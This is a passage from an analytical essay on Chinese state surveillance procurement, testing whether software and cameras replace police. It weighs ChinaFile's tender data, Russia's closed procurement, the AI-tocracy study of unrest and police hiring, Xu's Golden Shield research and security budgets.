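Notices for cameras rarely include how many people will watch them, but notices for software that monitors online opinion often include staffing numbers. ChinaFile's second study, *Message Control*, examined the software notices, so it is more useful for judging whether automation replaces people. It covered 3,108 notices from January 2007 to August 2020, including 1,271 awards, according to ChinaFile's *Methodology*. It concluded that buyers wanted the software to help human monitors and censors, not replace them.

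The staffing orders support that conclusion. In 2017 the propaganda department of Jiayuguan, a city in Gansu, complained that it could not keep up with online criticism, and asked for both monitoring software and a "public opinion service team". The national tax administration wanted ten people in three shifts to cover all 24 hours. In 2019 Beijing's traffic police asked for at least three analysts to provide warnings day and night. A hospital in Chengdu wanted a team of at least 50 to post comments.

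Some of the software did take over people's work. The traffic police in Lanzhou planned to use a program that would post automatic replies and "up-vote" other content to bury criticism, alongside human commenters from the city's internet news centre. These notices date from before language models could write convincing comments in bulk, so the balance between software and people may have changed since.

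The most revealing order came from the Beijing High People's Court in 2019. It wanted a system that would let at least 700 people post comments at once from 30,000 accounts that appeared to belong to people in many parts of China. An algorithm would grade the commenters. It would give no points for recycled comments and fewer points for slow ones, and it would deduct six points for a comment that hinted at paid commenting. The court still needed hundreds of workers but wanted closer control over them, which is close to the digital supervision that the commenter on Roff's post predicted.

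Many of these workers were to come from private companies, which created a loyalty problem. Buyers asked bidders for "political discernment" and made some of them sign confidentiality agreements. The central government trained and certified some of the analysts. So an order that reduces the state's own staff can leave the state relying on outsiders it trusts less. All of this concerns desk work, however, and deleting posts may be easier to automate than dispersing crowds.

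### One purchase, three notices

A single purchase can appear in the records several times. Suppose a county police bureau announces that it wants 400 cameras and will pay up to 10 million yuan. Two weeks later it corrects a specification and posts the details again. It then announces that it has awarded the contract for 9.2 million yuan. A program that adds up the notices will count three purchases, 1,200 cameras and 29.2 million yuan, although the bureau bought only 400 cameras for 9.2 million.

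ChinaFile's full collection has 76,375 notices and 22,061 awards, or about 3.5 notices for every award. Some of the extra notices are for purchases that were never awarded, or whose award notices officials failed to post or later removed. The number of notices is therefore far too high as a count of purchases, and the number of awards may be too low.

Counting only awards removes most of the duplicates, although ChinaFile thought a few might remain. It also loses the detail in the tenders. Matching the notices of each purchase by project number, where they have one, is better, with the description taken from the tender and the price from the award. Anyone who uses contracts as data points, as economists have done to study unrest and police hiring, has to deal with these duplicates first.

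Double counting matters less for growth rates than for totals. If every purchase produced three notices, the total would be three times too high in every year, but the percentage growth would still be correct. The growth rate is distorted only if the number of notices per purchase changes, for example because buyers start to publish more corrections.

### Why only 176 notices came from Xinjiang

Only 176 of the 76,375 notices (0.23 percent) came from Xinjiang, a region with about 1.7 percent of China's population (23.2 million out of some 1.39 billion). If notices had been proportional to population, there would have been about 1,275, seven times as many. Even that estimate is low, because Xinjiang spent far more per head on security than the rest of China.

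AFP had found thousands of security tenders in Xinjiang, so the region's real purchases were clearly much larger than the count of notices suggests. Population is only a rough guide to how many notices to expect, because one notice can cover a street corner or a whole county. Moyu's huge camera order, for example, might appear as a single entry. Large contracts could explain some of the shortfall, but a region in the middle of a security build-up should not have so few notices.

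ChinaFile thought officials had probably deleted notices after journalists wrote about them, or had never posted them on the national portal. It had no direct record of the deletions, but other evidence suggests that officials react to exposure. Qian and colleagues found that bidding documents often disappeared quickly and without notice. *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026) reports that after a UN report on human rights in Xinjiang drew on Chinese government websites in 2022, the authorities took down several of the sources and later restored them without the sensitive parts. An edited page can do more harm to research than a missing one, because a reader who never saw the original has no reason to suspect that anything was removed.

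If officials delete the notices that journalists write about, the missing ones will tend to be those that outsiders found most alarming. Those notices also matter most in a search for loyalty-replacing automation.

Secrecy rules hide other purchases. In 2018, Gansu's provincial government described its opinion monitoring system as "itself a top-secret system", though it did so in a published notice. Another buyer that year appeared only as a "certain work unit". A police force that hid its name this way would have failed the purchaser test in *State of Surveillance*, so the count could miss a notice even if it was online.

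China's definition of a state secret is also vague. Brussee notes that even unlabelled information can be a state secret if it could relate to national security. In 2022 China's cabinet, the State Council, warned that secrets could leak when people combine pieces of published government information, and four central bodies issued regulations on the matter in 2024. ChinaFile collected thousands of harmless-looking notices to find a pattern, which is close to what the cabinet warned about, so a cautious official has reason to withhold even a routine notice.

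Many gaps have more ordinary causes. Some provinces post their notices more diligently than others, so a low count may reflect incomplete publication rather than few purchases. Some notices appear only on provincial websites, which ChinaFile did not search systematically. For example, it found an order from the police of Tieling, a city in Liaoning, on the province's own site.

Police purchases can be harder to trace when they involve intermediary companies. As ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software* explains, governments usually award contracts to third-party suppliers, so the manufacturer's name may appear only deep in an attachment or not at all. Some agencies hired companies linked to state media without competitive bidding, which leaves fewer documents to find. If a state company buys the equipment and lets the police use it, the buyer's name will not match a list of police and Party offices.

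A search for equipment can also miss leases and service contracts, like those for Shanghai's police drones. Xiqiao, for example, rented the fibre-optic cables for its cameras.

The police can also use cameras they never bought. In 2017 Shawan county in Xinjiang had 484 cameras and planned a system with 4,791. The plan included a platform that would bring in video from hotels, petrol stations, schools and shops. A count of the county's purchases would leave out those private cameras.

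### How Russia closed its records

Deletions of Chinese procurement notices are hard to prove, but Russia closed some of its records by published decree, so the date and the official reason are known. On 3 November 2021, Interfax's *Five security, defense, and law enforcement agencies to do all procurement* reported that the Defence Ministry, the Foreign Intelligence Service, the Federal Security Service, the Federal Protection Service and the National Guard would make all their purchases through closed tenders from 1 January 2022, including purchases unrelated to defence or security.

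The National Guard matters most here because it includes Russia's riot police. According to the state news agency TASS, the government added it and the Federal Protection Service to a list that already contained three other bodies. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that the two dealt with state secrets, but that does not explain why their ordinary supplies had to be secret too. The government made the decision almost four months before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so it was not a response to wartime sanctions.

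Sanctions led to a separate closure in March 2022. Tatarstan's state procurement site told buyers in *They explained which purchases under the Law N 223-FZ are not placed* (2022) that organizations under sanctions no longer had to list their purchases on the public system. By August even the finance ministry could not see all the data, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Sealing sanctioned Russian state companies procurement data skewed statistics* (2022), which cited the newspaper Kommersant. The ministry's statistics for the first half of the year showed a fall in purchases by state companies, but the missing records had distorted them, so readers could have mistaken reduced disclosure for reduced buying.

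Suppliers may still have seen purchases that the closures hid from the public. In *Procurement of "sanctioned" companies should be conducted in a competitive way*, Russia's competition regulator, FAS, pressed for sanctioned companies to hold auctions on eight electronic platforms so that more bidders would take part. Some of those bidders may reveal information that the buyer no longer publishes.

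### Access to Chinese notices in 2025 and 2026

People outside China could still get many Chinese procurement notices in 2025 and 2026, but access had become unreliable. In November 2025 Brussee tested all 13,508 official government websites through home internet connections in 14 places. The share of sites that opened normally was 91.3 percent from Shanghai, about two-thirds from Hong Kong and Taiwan, and less than half from every other place.

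Most of the failures were probably not deliberate. About 10 percent of the sites appeared to block foreign users on purpose. Another 38 to 40 percent timed out, which Brussee attributes mainly to poor connections inside China because the time-outs were concentrated in places far from the main internet gateways. Censorship would probably have caused more time-outs in politically sensitive regions, but Xinjiang and Tibet had relatively few.

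Deliberate blocking varied by place and over time. Anhui province had blocked foreign visitors consistently since October 2022. Jiangxi blocked them from its provincial sites in early 2025 but had stopped by November. A researcher who tried the same Jiangxi site at both times could have concluded that records had been removed and later restored, when only access had changed. Brussee's results are grouped by region and level of government, so they do not establish how well the national procurement portal works from abroad.

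Recent research shows that people outside China were still obtaining notices. A September 2025 study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used 2,857 award notices, dated from January 2023 to December 2024, for AI-related contracts with the Chinese military. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) used procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 to study how restricted American chips reach China. Both subjects are sensitive, so officials had clearly not closed off everything that foreigners might want to read.

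Xinjiang's notices had not disappeared entirely either. On 21 May 2026 the police of Shule county published a tender on the national portal for equipment for "village governance". The commercial website BidsFactory copied it as *Shule County Public Security Bureau Village Governance Special Equipment Procurement Project* (2026). The copy gives the buyer, the bidding agent and the date, but no quantities, price or list of equipment, so it reveals very little about what the police wanted.

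It has become harder to find out who is behind the winning companies. Qichacha, a database of Chinese companies that US government agencies and think tanks had relied on, began asking for a Chinese phone number in April 2023, according to The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023). Users abroad also lost access to other commercial databases. The use of third-party suppliers is therefore a bigger obstacle than it was when ChinaFile did its research, because an award notice may provide only the supplier's name.

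### Filling the gaps

The best protection against deletion is to save notices as soon as they appear. ChinaFile and The Times could work with documents that were no longer online because ChinaFile had kept copies. Public archives such as the Wayback Machine can help with older pages, but only if somebody saved them in time. Comparing two saved versions of a page will show what an official removed. The attachments contain the most useful detail but are easy to miss. ChinaFile assumed it had failed to collect some even when the notices were still online.

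Budgets can reveal purchases that are missing from the tender notices. Xinjiang's handful of notices, for example, could not account for the jump in its security spending in 2017. Comparing budgets with notices works best for large gaps, and it cannot show what equipment was bought. It also fails for deals like Moyu's, where private investors pay first.

A sudden stop in police notices can also be informative if other notices are available for comparison. Xinjiang's sports authorities were still advertising on the national portal in August 2026, according to BidsFactory's *Xinjiang Digital Sports Platform Construction Project Phase I Public Tender Announcement* (2026). A technical fault would be unlikely if police notices from the region stopped while notices for sports, roads and schools continued. If all of them stopped together, the portal or the connection would be the first thing to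 check. ChinaFile made this kind of comparison when the number of surveillance notices it found fell in late 2019 and early 2020. Notices of all kinds had fallen on the portal, probably partly because of COVID-19, so ChinaFile did not treat the decline as a change in surveillance.

When only police notices are missing, the police may have stopped buying, moved to another website, hired a contractor or been ordered to keep their purchases secret. Even such an order would not reveal a motive, since Russia's secrecy rule covered the National Guard's ordinary supplies as well as its weapons. Researchers can use missing notices to decide where to look for other evidence, but should not count them as evidence that a ruler is replacing police.

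## Contracts, unrest and police hiring: a statistical test

Counting tenders shows what the police bought, but not why they bought it or what happened to their staff afterwards. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) addresses both questions statistically by linking Chinese government contracts to news reports of unrest and to police job listings. It concludes that unrest leads local police to buy facial recognition, that the technology then reduces unrest, and that police forces that buy more of it go on to hire fewer officers. The hiring result is the closest published measure of machines replacing police, but it has the weakest statistical support of the three.

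### Matching contracts to companies

Beraja and colleagues started with 2,997,105 contracts from 2013 to 2019, mostly from a Ministry of Finance database. To find purchases of facial recognition, they listed 7,837 Chinese companies that make it and looked for contracts with them. They found 28,023 contracts with public security buyers and 6,557 with others, such as state banks, hospitals and schools. The public security buyers were mainly police departments, but also included border control and "smart city" offices. In one contract from August 2018, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could recognize at least 30 million people.

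Sorting contracts by seller can overcount or undercount facial recognition purchases. The list includes Hikvision, so an order for ordinary Hikvision cameras would apparently count as facial recognition. The method would also miss many purchases through middlemen, whose names would not match a list of manufacturers. These errors make the results less precise, but they would not by themselves make purchases appear to rise after protests.

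The data on unrest came from GDELT, a project that uses software to extract events from news reports around the world. It recorded 9,267 episodes in China from 2014 to 2020, which Beraja and colleagues assigned to prefectures, the level of government between province and county. The episodes include protests, demands (for aid or a change of policy, for example) and threats (such as to boycott).

### Purchases after unrest

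Beraja and colleagues mainly compared unrest in a prefecture in one quarter with police purchases there in the next. They controlled for constant differences between prefectures and for changes that affected the whole country in the same quarter. A national campaign such as Sharp Eyes should therefore not produce the result, unless its local deadlines happened to follow local protests. The researchers also controlled for local GDP, population, government revenue and the amount of facial recognition the police had already bought.

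The table gives the main estimates in standard deviations, a measure of how widely values spread around their average. The last column converts them into everyday units, using the spread across prefectures that the article reports.

| What changed | What it was compared with | Estimate (standard error) | Rough size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition contracts, next quarter | 1 standard deviation more unrest | 0.199 (0.043) | 0.7 more contracts |
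| The same, using only unrest predicted from the weather | 1 standard deviation more unrest | 0.377 (0.084) | 1.3 more contracts |
| Police surveillance cameras, next quarter | 1 standard deviation more unrest | 0.436 (0.084) | 5,500 more cameras |
| Effect of protest-prone weather on unrest | 1 standard deviation more police facial recognition | −0.227 (0.115) | a quarter weaker |
| Police hires, a year later | 1 standard deviation more police facial recognition contracts | −0.072 (0.039) | 6 fewer hires |
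| Share of desk jobs among hires, a year later | 1 standard deviation more police facial recognition contracts | 0.047 (0.020) | 4.7 percentage points higher |

Prefectures averaged 2.4 unrest events a quarter, with a standard deviation of 18.5. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with 0.7 extra contracts, compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, rose sharply in the following quarter and then fell back. This timing suggests that the police were reacting to unrest, not just anticipating it.

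Something else could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. A fast-growing city, for example, might have more protests and a bigger police budget. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked for a cause of unrest unrelated to police budgets, and chose the weather. From 18 weather measurements, such as rainfall, wind and visibility, they used a statistical procedure called LASSO to select the combinations that best predicted unrest. The strongest predictor was thunder on a day when there was unrest elsewhere in China. Using only the unrest that these combinations predicted, they found that police still bought more facial recognition afterwards.

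The weather estimate is almost twice as large as the simple one, but the simple one is safer to rely on because the weather estimate depends on how the procedure randomly divides the data. When Beraja and colleagues repeated the procedure with 100 different random draws, the median estimate was 0.241, and their published figure was higher than about 87 percent of the results.

### Whether the purchases reduced unrest

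It is harder to tell whether facial recognition reduced unrest. Police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make the technology look useless or even harmful. Dizikes (2023), in *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* for MIT News, notes that the economists could not estimate the effect directly. They instead tested whether weather conducive to protests led to less unrest in prefectures whose police already had more facial recognition, and found that it did. An extra standard deviation of the technology weakened the link between weather and unrest by about a quarter.

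Cameras alone made no measurable difference to the link, but cameras combined with facial recognition weakened it by more than half. If this is right, the number of cameras is a poor guide to how much control the police have gained, and software orders are a better one.

Beraja and colleagues used a placebo test to check whether prefectures that buy a lot of AI have less unrest simply because they are better governed. The test used facial recognition purchases by hospitals, banks and other non-police organizations. If good government explained the result, these purchases should have weakened the link too, but the estimate was −0.044, too small to distinguish from zero.

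The placebo test helps but is not conclusive. The police estimate differs from zero and the non-police estimate is close to zero, but that does not show that the two differ from each other. Assuming they are independent, the gap between them is only 1.5 to 1.7 standard errors, depending on the controls, and researchers usually look for about two.

There are also theoretical reasons for caution. Nandong, in *State surveillance and collective dissent*, models a government that uses surveillance to decide whether to repress. In this model, surveillance can create fear, but it can also increase dissent by giving citizens an opportunity to coordinate. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, accepts that surveillance can chill speech and identify opponents in the short run, but doubts that AI can predict and prevent dissent on a large scale. Beraja and colleagues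 measured unrest in the same quarter as the weather, so their result fits the claim about short-run effects.

### Doubts about the protest counts and the weather

News reports are an uncertain measure of unrest in a country that censors its press. Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that such reports may even help the central government monitor local officials. They also compared GDELT with other counts, including one from Radio Free Asia, and found very similar levels of unrest.

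The paper's best reply is to analyze the three kinds of event separately, because censors are likely to treat them differently. Police bought more facial recognition after each kind. The dampening effect appears for protests, but for demands the estimate is too small to distinguish from zero.

Only about a quarter of the events were protests. A report that residents demanded a change of policy counts as unrest, even if nobody went out on the streets. The summary table's average of 2.419 events across 8,167 observations also implies a total of nearly 19,800, more than twice the 9,267 that the article reports, though the two figures may count events differently. A uniform overcount would not change the estimates in standard deviations, but it might distort the conversions into numbers of events.

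Censorship remains a bigger problem for the dampening result than for the purchasing result. Police who acquire better surveillance may also get better at keeping news of protests from reporters. Reported unrest would then respond less to the weather, as Beraja and colleagues found, even if protests were no less common.

The weather method assumes that weather affects police purchases only through unrest. Storms could violate this assumption by damaging cameras that the police then have to replace, or by reducing local income and tax revenue. Beraja and colleagues show that controlling for income and revenue hardly changes the estimate. They also tested the weather variables without information about unrest elsewhere, and found that none predicted purchases. This answers the objection about broken cameras well, since a storm would damage cameras regardless of unrest in other cities.

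Weather alone did not strongly predict unrest, so the method depends on combining weather with unrest elsewhere. Beraja and colleagues got similar results with a simpler set of weather measures and with other estimation methods. The evidence is fairly strong that unrest leads to purchases, but weaker that the purchases then reduce unrest.

### Fewer recruits, and more of them at desks

Beraja and colleagues treated hiring as a side question, giving it little more than a paragraph in the article and a table in the online appendix. Their data came from OffCN Education Technology, a private company that provides job-market services for the public sector. Its website listed the police posts that each department advertised and filled each year. The listings for 2013 to 2019 contained about 15,500 different positions. Beraja and colleagues sorted the 2,000 most common by hand into field jobs, such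 as street patrol, and office jobs, which require more education. They used keywords to sort the rest.

They then compared each prefecture's facial recognition contracts with its police hiring a year later. One standard deviation more contracts was associated with 0.072 standard deviations fewer hires. The average prefecture hired 59 officers a year, with a standard deviation of 85, so the difference is about six officers, or a tenth of the average. The share of office jobs among the new hires was 4 to 5 percentage points higher.

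Together, these estimates suggest that the whole reduction was in field jobs. In the average department, 14 of 32 hires a year were for desk jobs. At that rate, a prefecture that hired 59 officers would hire about 26 for desk jobs and 33 for field jobs. With six fewer hires and the higher desk share, it would still hire about 26 for desk jobs, but only 27 for field jobs. This fits the economists' interpretation that facial recognition substitutes for patrol officers and complements the staff who analyse its output.

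The estimate is very uncertain. With a standard error of 0.039, the data are compatible with anything from about 13 fewer hires to no change. If facial recognition had no connection with hiring, chance would still produce a result at least this large six to seven times in a hundred, above the usual limit of five. The real uncertainty is probably greater. In their main results, Beraja and colleagues allowed for the tendency of figures from the same prefecture to move together over time. The notes to the hiring table don't mention this adjustment, and leaving it out usually makes results look more certain than they are. The change in the desk share is statistically firmer but has the same problem.

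The hiring result also does not establish that the purchases affected police hiring. Beraja and colleagues compared each prefecture with itself over time, removed changes common to the whole country, and controlled for local government revenue and, in one version, population. They did not use the weather or any other outside cause to isolate the effect of the purchases. Using the weather would not have solved the problem, because it predicts purchases only through unrest, and unrest can affect police hiring directly, as it did in Xinjiang after the 2009 riots.

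Several ordinary explanations remain. A police chief who spends more on software may have less money for recruits. Controlling for revenue does not rule this out, because revenue measures how much the local government collects, not how the police divide their budget. A department might also expand by recruiting heavily and buying equipment in the same year, then recruit less the next year because it has filled its posts. Or the technology may have made patrols more efficient, which would be routine modernization. The job listings are not enough to tell these explanations apart, and they contain no information about whether anyone doubted the officers' loyalty.

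The listings also seem to cover only a small part of police recruitment. They average 59 hires in each of 344 prefectures, or about 20,000 a year nationwide. Xinjiang alone advertised more than four times as many security posts in the year to July 2017, almost all for assistants. If police across China left at the rate that Zenz and Leibold assumed for Xinjiang, the country would need nearly 80,000 recruits a year just to maintain the number of police they estimated nationally. Even if that estimate is too high, the listings must leave out many recruits, probably including most contract assistants. A city could hire fewer regular officers and more assistants, and end up with more police than before.

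The listings, like Xinjiang's job adverts, measure only new hiring, so a fall in hiring also does not mean a fall in police numbers. SCCEI's *Autocracy and AI Innovation*, a Stanford research centre's summary of an earlier version of the study, nonetheless described the result as a reduction in "the number of police".

Even a reliable hiring result would support only part of the dependence argument, because officers still have to make the arrests. Fewer patrol officers would mean fewer people who could refuse, but the study does not measure the strength of the People's Armed Police. The desk staff who handle alerts also have some power, because they can ignore them or leak information.

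Beraja and colleagues also tested whether recent police hiring could explain facial recognition's apparent dampening effect on unrest. The effect was almost unchanged when they controlled for hiring, which suggests that facial recognition was not just a proxy for recruitment. If the effect is real, police with more facial recognition could contain unrest better at the same level of recent hiring. A ruler might then manage with fewer officers, but the test does not show whether any ruler has chosen to do so.

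The national pattern differs from that in Xinjiang, where the authorities bought equipment and hired on a huge scale at the same time. But the study is a poor test of Xinjiang because its main analysis leaves out contracts with provincial governments, which account for almost 40 percent of Xinjiang's public security contracts for facial recognition. No study published between 2024 and 2026 appears to have repeated the hiring test with newer contracts or with total police numbers.

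### Unrest as a clue to motive

The procurement records leave out motives, so Beraja and colleagues infer them from local unrest. They classify a public security contract as politically motivated if the prefecture had above-median unrest in the previous quarter. They acknowledge that this is a proxy, since they cannot observe the motive.

The proxy is more reliable across thousands of contracts than for a single one. By the simple estimate, five extra unrest events in a quarter are associated with only about 0.2 extra contracts in the next, so police would probably have placed most orders that follow a small protest anyway. If a county buys facial recognition after a demonstration, the timing is only weak evidence that the demonstration prompted the purchase, even though the average pattern across China is fairly clear.

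The link with unrest also suggests that officials bought the technology because they feared protesters, which is a different motive from the one in the dependence argument. A ruler who trusted the police completely would still have reason to buy cameras after a riot. Evidence that purchases rose after officers refused orders or leaked documents would be more relevant, but GDELT's counts of protests, demands and threats are not designed to provide it.

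Beraja and colleagues also used the classification to study the companies that won the contracts. In the two years after their first politically motivated contract, companies produced about ten more software products (a 48.6 percent increase), roughly half of them for commercial customers. They were also about three times as likely to start exporting as companies whose first contract was with a non-police buyer in a prefecture with similar unrest.

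### Surveillance that increased police spending

An earlier study by the political scientist Xu Xu, *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020), points in the opposite direction on police work. It examined the Golden Shield Project, a national surveillance system that the Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. The first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations, and to internet monitoring tools. The second added street cameras.

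Xu argues that dictators cannot easily tell strong opponents from people with milder complaints, because strong opponents have good reason to hide their views. Dictators therefore spend money on welfare and public services to keep the moderates from joining a protest. Surveillance makes it easier to identify the strong opponents, and arresting them is cheaper than paying for services for everyone. Xu expected surveillance to increase targeted repression and reduce welfare spending.

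To test this, he compared changes in Chinese counties that had completed the system with changes in counties that had not. For the first phase, he used local budgets from 1994 to 2007. The ministry had commended about 40 prefectures for their work in completing this phase, and he treated these as the early finishers. For the second phase, he used 4,531 detentions of political prisoners between 2006 and 2017, from a database kept by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC). About 660 counties and districts received the cameras early, in three waves completed in 2008, 2010 and 2012.

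Xu found that surveillance raised local spending on public security and the number of political prisoners, and reduced spending on welfare and other public goods. The security budgets he used cover police, prosecutors and courts but not the Golden Shield system itself, which the central government mostly paid for, so the increase was not just the cost of the new equipment. The extra money could have gone to salaries, buildings or other equipment, so the increase does not prove that police numbers rose.

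One of Xu's examples shows how surveillance can create police work. A local official in Sichuan province told him in 2015 that when a petitioner on the blacklist booked a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. Because of the alert, the police had to respond to a trip they might not otherwise have known about.

Xu's evidence also has weaknesses. Prefectures praised for finishing early may have had better-funded or more ambitious police, whose budgets would have grown anyway. Xu controlled for earlier spending and matched similar counties to address this, but the budget data cover only two years after the first phase ended. The camera evidence is stronger because counties received the system at different times, and past political arrests did not predict which ones the authorities chose. But human rights groups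 supplied many of the political prisoner records, and they may hear about more cases in some places than in others.

Both studies can be right. Xu's budget data end in 2007, before the police had modern facial recognition, whereas Beraja and colleagues studied purchases from 2013 to 2019. Spending can also rise while hiring falls if the police pay officers more or buy more equipment. Databases that give officers names to follow up may increase the demand for police, while software that recognizes faces on a street may reduce the need for patrols.

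Xu's results are also relevant to Roff's argument that surveillance would let a ruler intimidate supporters instead of rewarding them. In the counties Xu studied, surveillance appears to have replaced some of the welfare that kept the public content. A ruler who replaces welfare with surveillance may come to depend more on the police, because he has given up part of what kept people from protesting.

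## Budgets: spending on people against spending on machines

Xu found that police spending rose after surveillance arrived, but did not establish whether the extra money paid for officers or equipment. If a ruler were replacing police with machines, wages should take a shrinking share of the budget and equipment a growing one. China's national figures cannot show this directly because they break down security spending by agency, not by wages and equipment. Individual departments publish more detail, but they record spending on some workers and many machines under headings that mention neither.

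### What counts as domestic security

China's domestic security budget pays for police, courts, prosecutors, the justice system (including prisons), and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that deals with riots and other emergencies. Official spending was 1.44 trillion yuan in 2022. Ordinary police, under the Ministry of Public Security, received 832.7 billion of this and the armed police 145.5 billion. The total leaves out the Communist Party's political and legal commissions, which oversee the police. The Ministry of State Security, which handles espionage and political threats, keeps its full budget secret, although some provinces publish a budget line for it.

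Local governments paid 86 percent of the 2022 total, up from 83 percent in 2012. The armed police are the main exception. Zenz calculates in *Corralling the People's Armed Police* (China Brief, 2018) that the central government paid 73.2 percent of the force's costs in 2016.

A regional budget can leave out most of the spending on armed police stationed there. Xinjiang recorded only 1.5 billion yuan of armed police spending in 2016. Zenz estimated that Beijing spent another 10 to 20 billion on troops in the region, while the region's entire security budget was about 30 billion. The range is wide because he had to assume a troop count of between 80,000 and 160,000. Money listed locally as armed police spending could also go to work other than policing. In the city of Kashgar, 98.2 percent of it went to firefighting in 2016, because fire brigades then belonged to the armed police.

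In a reorganization that began in 2018, China moved the fire brigades out of the armed police to a new Ministry of Emergency Management, outside the security budget, and the border guards to the Ministry of Public Security, whose share of the budget rose. Recorded spending on the armed police then fell 40 percent, from 205.6 billion yuan in 2018 to 123.6 billion in 2019. The official table that contains this drop also gives 2019 spending as 118.7 percent of the 2018 level, which suggests that the finance ministry had changed what it counted, so the drop doesn't show that China was shrinking the force most likely to face a crowd.

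### Inside a police budget

A budget's title can reveal little about whose spending it covers. China's Ministry of Public Security (2019) published a departmental budget that covers 31 units, including the ministry's own offices, a police dog base in Kunming, a forensics centre, a traffic research institute and several police universities. It excludes five specialized police departments, such as the one for civil aviation, even though the ministry lists them as its own. City and county police, who employ most officers and buy most cameras, have separate local budgets. If spending on wages fell in the ministry's budget, the people who had left might be lecturers or laboratory staff rather than police officers.

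Chinese departmental budgets usually separate basic spending, which keeps an office running, from project spending on particular tasks. They also sort costs by type, with salaried officers under wages and benefits and purchased robots or cameras under capital spending. Payments to a company that provides guards or drone pilots normally come under goods and services, together with repairs and office supplies. A police force that replaces 100 employees with 100 contract guards will therefore report lower spending on wages, although the same number of people are doing the work.

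A project's budget often combines several kinds of cost. The Shanghai Municipal Finance Bureau published an evaluation of the traffic police's camera programme for 2025, under which cameras were later ordered for 164 junctions. The programme's cost includes new and replacement cameras, maintenance, data charges, and fees for outside firms that supervise the spending and the engineering. The police mainly replaced old cameras and added relatively few new ones. The programme's total cost, or an increase in it, would not show how many more cameras the police had.

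Some spending on technology is not recorded as equipment. Under 大客流监测的合同, a "contract for monitoring large crowds", the Shanghai police agreed to pay 1,166,000 yuan for seven months of monitoring from 21 November 2025. They bought this as a service, so the supplier may own any cameras and computers involved. In July 2026 the police invited bids to maintain a criminal investigation system whose free warranty had run out. The tender document, Shanghai Public Security Bureau's *智慧刑侦实战应用系统（2026 年运维项目）* (2026), gives a budget of 1,449,497 yuan. If a police force rented most of its technology, its equipment spending could fall even as it relied more on machines.

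### Rising spending as a sign of weakness

China's official spending on domestic security overtook its spending on national defence in 2011, and commentators often took the increase as proof that the Communist Party had a strong grip on society. The political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens disputed this reading in *Rethinking China's Coercive Capacity* (2017). She examined spending from 1992 to 2012 and found more evidence of limits on the state's coercive capacity than of its strength.

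Greitens argued that total security spending means little unless we also know how the state spends the money and how serious a threat it faces. Security spending had grown, but its share of national expenditure had not. The growth also had precedents, and the level was not necessarily high compared with other countries. The problems the police had to manage had grown over the same period. Some of the places that struggled to pay for security may also have faced the most acute threats. She also warned against assuming that police chiefs who gained political rank had become better at controlling the public.

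Her argument is a useful corrective to alarming totals, but a constant share of a fast-growing budget still buys much more equipment. International comparisons that convert Chinese spending at market exchange rates can also understate the size of the force, because a given sum in dollars pays for more officers where police wages are low. The claim about threats is harder to test, because the amount of unrest in official records may depend on how many police are looking for it.

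The pattern Greitens described continued after 2012. Security spending doubled from 711.2 billion yuan in 2012 to 1.44 trillion in 2022, but its share of all government spending fell only from 5.6 to 5.5 percent. Inflation also accounted for part of the increase. If prices rose by 2 percent a year, for example, spending grew by about 66 percent over the decade after inflation, instead of 102 percent.

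More recently the whole budget has almost stopped growing. *China's general public budget spending up 1 pct in 2025* (Xinhua, 2026) reports total spending of 28.7395 trillion yuan and a 1.7 percent fall in revenue. If security kept its 2022 share of spending, it received about 1.6 trillion yuan in 2025.

The regional differences also persisted. In 2012, average security spending per person in Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang was 2.8 times the average elsewhere, and by 2022 it was more than three times as high. Xinjiang's surge under Chen Quanguo was therefore part of a wider pattern of heavy spending in politically sensitive places. Higher spending could mean that the state has more control there, or that control is harder and more expensive to maintain.

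If the argument about weakness is right, a local government may want cameras simply because it cannot afford more patrols. National leaders have worried that financial pressure also leads police to impose improper fines and seize property, and in spring 2025 prosecutors began a campaign against law enforcement for profit. A police force under that pressure might automate to save money even if its officers were entirely loyal, or it might be unable to afford the machines.

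### Why the equipment share needs a headcount

Suppose a police bureau pays 8,000 officers 100,000 yuan each and spends 200 million yuan on equipment. Wages come to 800 million yuan, so equipment makes up 20 percent of the total. The next year, the equipment share rises to 33 percent. The table gives three ways this could have happened, with amounts in millions of yuan.

| What the bureau did | Wages | Equipment | Contract guards | Equipment as a share of wages and equipment | People at work |
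|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 800 | 200 | 0 | 20% | 8,000 officers |
| Doubled equipment spending | 800 | 400 | 0 | 33% | 8,000 officers |
| Cut half its officers | 400 | 200 | 0 | 33% | 4,000 officers |
| Moved half the jobs to a security company | 400 | 200 | 400 | 33% | 4,000 officers and 4,000 guards |

When the bureau doubles its equipment spending to 400 million, equipment rises to a third of its budget and nobody loses a job. When it instead halves its wage bill to 400 million, equipment reaches the same share without any extra spending on machines. Contracting work out to the security company also produces that share, with as many people at work as before, because the bureau leaves its payments to the company out of the total. If it included them, equipment would still be 20 percent of its budget. Anyone comparing equipment shares between two police forces has to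 check that both treat contract staff in the same way.

The wage bill can also hide job losses. If the bureau cut its staff from 8,000 to 6,400 and raised average pay to 125,000 yuan, it would still spend 800 million on wages. Its equipment share would stay at 20 percent even though a fifth of the officers had gone. Changes in equipment prices can be hidden too, since a bureau that pays half as much per camera can buy twice as many without changing its budget.

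Analysts should therefore read budget shares alongside headcounts, preferably with officers, assistants and contractors counted separately and by unit. A loss of 1,600 clerks would matter much less to the dependence argument than a loss of 1,600 riot police. Beraja and colleagues found reduced police hiring, which is closer to this kind of evidence but is not a headcount.

### Security gates and the people who staff them

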